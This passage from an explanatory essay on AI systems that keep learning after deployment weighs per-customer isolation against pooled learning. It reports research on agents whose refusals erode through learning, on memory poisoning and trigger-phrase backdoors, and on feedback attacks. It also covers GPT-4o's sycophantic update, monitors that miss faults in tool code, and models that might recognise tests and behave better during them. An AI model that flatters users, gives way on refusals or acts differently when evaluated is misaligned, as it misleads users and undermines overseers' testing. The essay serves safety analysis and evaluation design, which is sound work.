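Isolation stops sharing between customers, but customers differ enormously in size, and a large one can pool what its own teams learn. Suppose a bank has 1,000 teams that have each done 1,000 tasks, and another team's task is worth a tenth as much to a team as one of its own. The calculation is then the same as for 1,000 pooled customers, and the bank reaches the same 3.1% failure rate without sharing anything outside the company.

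The table's figures for the bank are optimistic because they count every task at full value. If the bank's 100,000 monthly tasks come from 100 teams, and other teams' tasks count a tenth as much as a team's own, the failure rate after a month is 6.1% instead of 3.2%. That is still less than half the mid-sized firm's rate. Under the strictest isolation, large customers would therefore get much of the benefit of pooling, but small ones would get none.

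Larger customers also have more kinds of work to learn from. A national government employs lawyers, nurses, engineers, tax inspectors and gardeners. If it were a single customer and let one shared copy learn from all of them, that copy would be closer to the AI that Patel imagined, which learns every job in the economy. The provider would still have kept every promise to isolate customers from one another. But the copy might not learn well from such a mixture, because some adapters merge badly, and a sensible government would keep its tax and medical records apart.

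A provider can also be its own large customer. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over one industry after another, running the businesses themselves to gain real-world experience they can't get otherwise. An AI company could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be slow and very expensive, which is partly why he expects the owners of good data to have more bargaining power than they realise.

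If an AI company bought an accounting firm, it could train its base model on how the firm's staff handled difficult audits and ship the result to every customer. The firm would still owe its clients confidentiality, so it would have to remove or withhold much of its data. But other accounting firms that used the model would receive what it had learned from a competitor the AI company owned, even though they had refused to share their own data.

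## Which risks come with each upgrade

A fleet can become more capable without becoming more dangerous. If every accounting agent halves its error rate, customers benefit, and the danger grows only if the agents also start doing things they shouldn't or someone puts their new skills to harmful use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues therefore describe a learning system in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* by both its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), either of which can change as the system learns at work.

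The danger of a new skill depends partly on who gets it. Suppose a security company's instance becomes very good at finding holes in software. If it learns alone, the skill stays with a company that has a legitimate use for it. If the provider pools what instances learn, the skill can end up in the base model and reach people who want to break into networks. A pooled system can also have a combination of skills that no single customer has. For example, Patel's AI that has learned every job would also have learned the dangerous parts of those jobs.

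A narrow copy can still do a lot of damage where it works. A copy that knows only one bank's payment system, but has permission to use it, is a bigger threat to that bank than a much broader system with no access to it.

| | Copies that learn alone | One model that learns from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of skill in one system | Usually narrow, except at very large customers | Broad |
| Unwanted change in values | Copies can change in different ways | Every customer gets the same change |
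| Detection | Thousands of copies, some of them closed to the provider | One model to test before each release |
| Correction | The provider must repair each copy or erase what it learned | The provider can restore an earlier version |
| Failures that hit many customers together | Possible if the learning algorithm or base model has a flaw | Possible for the same reasons, and also through one customer's bad data |

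### Tests of the released model miss what the copies become

Testing a frozen model before release makes sense because customers then use the same model that the testers examined. A model that learns after release can change until the test results no longer apply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, users sometimes object to a refusal and explain that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in. After six months, the original test no longer reflects how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

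If each copy learns separately, the weights the provider tested become the starting point for thousands of different systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that the provider should ideally test a system after each change, but that this is infeasible when every user's copy changes often. Testing a sample takes less work but can easily miss rare failures. If one copy in 1,000 has begun to help with fraud, a provider that tests 100 random copies has less than a 10% chance of finding one. It would have to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

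The provider may not be able to take a sample. If a bank keeps its instance's notes in its own cloud account, the rule that protects the bank's secrets also hides any change in the instance's conduct from the provider. The provider could instead send its tests to the bank, whose software could run them and return only a score, which would reveal very little about the bank's business. The software should switch learning off during the tests, because otherwise the instance might learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

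Pooling makes testing much easier, because the provider holds the one model that everybody will use. The provider can test for weeks if it is willing to delay the release, but a company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, has to finish testing within hours.

### Harmless work can weaken safety behaviour

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become less safe when they learn only from harmless tasks. The agents did ordinary work on websites and saved lessons from it as text, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the saved lessons with longer general instructions to check whether extra text alone caused any change. The table shows the share of harmful requests the agents carried out.

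| Model | Before learning | With saved lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

What the agents learned clearly mattered. The lessons told them how to get tasks done and almost never when to stop. In simulated households, Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety test every 20 steps. All seven models they tried got worse early on, and none returned to its original level.

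Some of this was because the agents became more capable. The researchers reviewed cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly fixed a formatting problem in the agent's output that had stopped the task from working. Those agents had become better at carrying out harmful requests, but not necessarily more willing to do so. Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

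*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that after a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated memories, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

These are older models, but *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in newer ones, including GPT 5.6 Luna. Its agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user and could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers paired each learning agent with one that couldn't learn, then switched learning off and gave both the same new tasks. Learning raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the learning agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the others failed none. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked to.

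That gap greatly overstates the everyday risk, because Das and colleagues searched for cases in which a learning agent failed and its frozen partner did not. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and frozen agents failed 833 (24%). Even these rates are skewed, because the search kept adjusting tasks to make learning agents fail. The results are good evidence that learning can cause such failures, but they don't show how often the failures happen in normal use.

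The failures were partly visible in the agents' written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 56 of 79 harmful responses (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning showed no sign of harm.

### Limiting what training can change

Training the weights carries a similar risk. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, carried out only 2% to 3% of harmful requests before this training. Ordinary training raised the average to 36.7% for Qwen2.5 and 44.2% for Llama 3.1.

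Bach and colleagues suspected that some examples did most of the damage. For each example they calculated the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would push the weights:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta) \rVert$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Large gradients often came from questions with very short answers, where a model trained to be a helpful assistant would have written much more. The researchers discarded examples with extreme errors, then trained on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median.

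| Model | Harmful requests carried out: ordinary training | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The models learned their tasks as well as with ordinary training, or nearly so, and sometimes better, though selecting the examples increased the computation required by 51%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by one or two points. A provider could build this selection into the learning algorithm and run it inside a customer's account, because it doesn't require a collection of safety examples or anyone to read the data.

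Selection offers no guarantee, however, and all three models still averaged at least 6% with it. It assumes that the size of an example's gradient predicts how much harm the example will do, and Bach and colleagues tested this assumption only on harmless data. An attacker might be able to write harmful examples with ordinary gradients.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do offer a guarantee. Let $\phi$ be 1 when a model gets a test question wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and let $u(D)$ be the change that training on some dataset $D$ makes to the weights. They want the average error to stay below a limit $\delta$ whatever the dataset is:

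$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta + u(D))] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } D$$

One method is to calculate a safe range for each weight, so that the model still passes its tests with any combination of values inside the ranges. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 and its safe range is 1.9 to 2.3. If a customer's data would move it to 2.5, the system sets it to 2.3 instead. The provider can calculate the ranges before release without seeing the customer's data, which makes the method very attractive for isolated copies.

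The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The starting model must already pass, and somebody must have turned "safe" into a score with fixed upper and lower limits. The test questions must also be independent samples of the situations that the guarantee is meant to cover. With $N$ questions and an accepted chance $\beta$ of being wrong, the worst error rate calculated on the sample must satisfy

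$$\hat{\phi} \leq \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

To be 99% confident that the true rate is below 5%, a provider with 1,000 test questions needs a measured rate of 0.2% or lower. With 10,000 questions, 3.5% is low enough. Either way, the guarantee covers an average, so a model could meet it and still respond terribly to one rare request. It also doesn't cover kinds of request that were missing from the test.

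Model size is the biggest practical obstacle. In deep networks, the calculated ranges become narrower than necessary and can leave the early layers barely able to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and the sentiment of reviews, which are all far simpler than a leading language model's work. Limits on weights also don't control how notes affect the model. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe without any change to their weights, so a provider would have to test the model together with the notes it might read.

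### One customer's bad data

A copy that learns alone can still pick up malicious content from outside. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that even when each user's memory is kept strictly separate, an attacker can plant harmful content in a web page, document or email that the agent will read. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that reach later sessions through an agent's memory, even when the requests and tool results in those sessions are clean. If a company's staff share one memory, a single compromised account can affect everyone's answers, but the damage stays within that company.

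Pooling removes this boundary. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only send prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. When they trained a model with 7 billion weights on feedback containing 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose a false financial claim over the correct answer 73% of the time, up from 34%. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider that checked only for lost abilities wouldn't have noticed the attack.

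The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answer instead of choosing between two. In most of these tests, its answers went back to what they had been before the attack. Insecure programming habits were an exception, appearing in 60% of its answers when a tenth of the training data was malicious. Commercial providers may also have defences that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

Honest customers' data may not drown out one attacker's, even when there is far more of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch and mixed in documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest,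 and the bad documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

A hidden behaviour like this is also hard to find, because the model acts normally until somebody uses the phrase that triggers it. Having a single model makes testing easier, but the provider still has to know what to test for.

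A larger pool is also more likely to contain an attacker. Suppose one customer in 50,000 is malicious. A provider that pools data from 1,000 customers has about a 2% chance of including at least one attacker, but with 100,000 customers the chance is 86%. Those 100,000 customers would include two attackers on average, and if the copies learn separately, each attacker can corrupt only their own copy.

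Differential privacy would help here too, because the noise that hides one customer's contribution also weakens a hidden behaviour that one customer tries to plant. An attacker with many accounts could still get around it. Methods for merging adapters offer no such protection, and a method that preserves a single customer's rare lesson well may preserve a planted behaviour equally well.

### A shared mistake and a shared rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

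OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows that a shared update can go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

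The update made the model more sycophantic partly because it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory had a smaller and less certain role, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

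Having a single model to test before release helped OpenAI little, because its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI corrected the problem much more quickly, and everyone had the previous model back within a week of the first release. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

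Suppose OpenAI had instead shipped a learning algorithm that let each user's copy learn from that user's own ratings. Many copies could have learned to flatter, each from one person who liked agreement, without any data passing between users. The copies would have changed at different speeds, and each person would have seen only their own. OpenAI could have switched the algorithm off for everybody at once, but that wouldn't have removed what the copies had already learned. Restoring the original weights and deleting the notes would have removed the flattery, along with everything useful they had learned.

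Isolating instances doesn't make their failures independent, since they can each learn the same bad habit on their own, just as they can the same billing code. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, seven different models all changed in the same direction.

A provider might try to repair a copy by repeating its safety training, but this could damage the skills the customer wants to keep. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe a way to reduce the damage. They calculate how a change in the weights would affect a few reference skills, then remove the part of each safety update that would make those skills worse. In symbols, if $g_i$ is the gradient for reference skill $i$, the update $\Delta\theta$ must satisfy

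$$\langle g_i, \Delta\theta \rangle = 0$$

This protects the chosen skills only approximately, and only for small steps, and it gives no overall guarantee of safety or skill. Sun and colleagues tested it on general abilities such as reasoning. To protect what a hospital's copy had learned about that hospital, the provider would need examples of the hospital's work or would have to run the repair inside the hospital's account.

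### Patel's case for regular inspections

Patel argues that the way companies align their models "would need to totally change", because almost all current techniques are designed to make a frozen set of weights behave well. He knew of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights constantly change. Bach, Elmecker-Plakolm and their colleagues were already working on parts of this problem, but they used small models and narrow tests, which mostly supports his point. The 2025 conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* also warned that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single unchanging base model.

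Patel compares the new problem to raising children. Parents can't control everything their children learn, so they try to give them enough common sense and basic values to cope with bad ideas. The comparison is helpful for copies that learn alone, but pooling adds a danger that parents don't face, because one copy's bad ideas could spread to all the others overnight.

He also thinks governments should not lock in rules that rely on a single check before release. If they want to evaluate providers, he suggests monthly or quarterly risk inspections. These are better than a single check for a model that keeps changing, but even a month may be too long between inspections. A company that retrains every five hours could release about 144 versions in that time.

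Inspections on fixed calendar dates also suit some customers much better than others. In the earlier example, a bank gives its instance 100,000 tasks a month and a clinic gives its own 10. Inspecting after every 1,000 tasks instead would mean visiting the bank 100 times a month and the clinic about once every eight years. It would make more sense to combine a maximum time between inspections with a trigger based on how much the system has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar trigger, a limit on how far a system may drift before it needs another evaluation. It also suggests logging what the system has learned and checking whether the parts of the network that produce refusals are still intact. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking those parts as a network changes.

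### Testing the learning algorithm before release

Nobody can test every future copy, so a provider should also test the procedure that produces the copies. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose building simulated environments where a system learns from realistic users over many sessions. At regular intervals, the testers would turn learning off, measure the system's skills and behavior, and turn learning back on.

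For example, a provider could create 1,000 simulated customers, including clinics, banks, security companies, people who argue with every refusal and a few outright attackers. Each would get a copy of the same base model with the same learning algorithm, alongside a frozen copy for comparison. The provider would test the copies after 100 tasks, 1,000 tasks and so on. Here are invented results for two algorithms:

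| Tasks completed | Algorithm A: work done correctly | Algorithm A: harmful requests carried out | Algorithm B: work done correctly | Algorithm B: harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 76% | 4% | 72% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 11% | 84% | 3% |

The two algorithms would score the same in a test at release, and A would score higher in a test of skill alone. Most providers should probably still choose B. They should also check the worst copies, because an average of 3% could mean that all copies are slightly unreliable or that a few will do almost anything.

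Parts of such a test already exist. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) scores a model and its learning method together over a series of related problems, sometimes changing the environment partway through. Das and colleagues' pairs of learning and frozen agents could be used to measure conduct. A provider could combine the two and run the test without any customer's data, so it would be possible even under full isolation.

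Even if none of the 1,000 simulated copies went wrong, the provider could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%, so a fleet of 100,000 could still contain up to about 300 bad copies. This estimate also assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones, and that the model doesn't recognise the test and behave better during it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, so that a tiny difference in early experience leads to very different behaviour later. Testers could check for this by giving two copies identical experiences except for one message. If the copies end up behaving very differently, the system is hard to predict. Similar behaviour wouldn't prove that the system is predictable, because a different message might still have made the copies diverge. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour,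 and simulated customers may not trigger all of them.

They recommend designing learning systems with these limits in mind. A provider could stop a copy from learning once its experience exceeds the range where predictions are reliable, and could pause or reverse its learning if a monitor detected a shift into unfamiliar behaviour. If the simulations covered only 10,000 tasks, the clinic's copy could keep learning for decades, but the bank's would reach the limit in about three days. The provider would then have to run longer simulations before letting the bank's copy continue.
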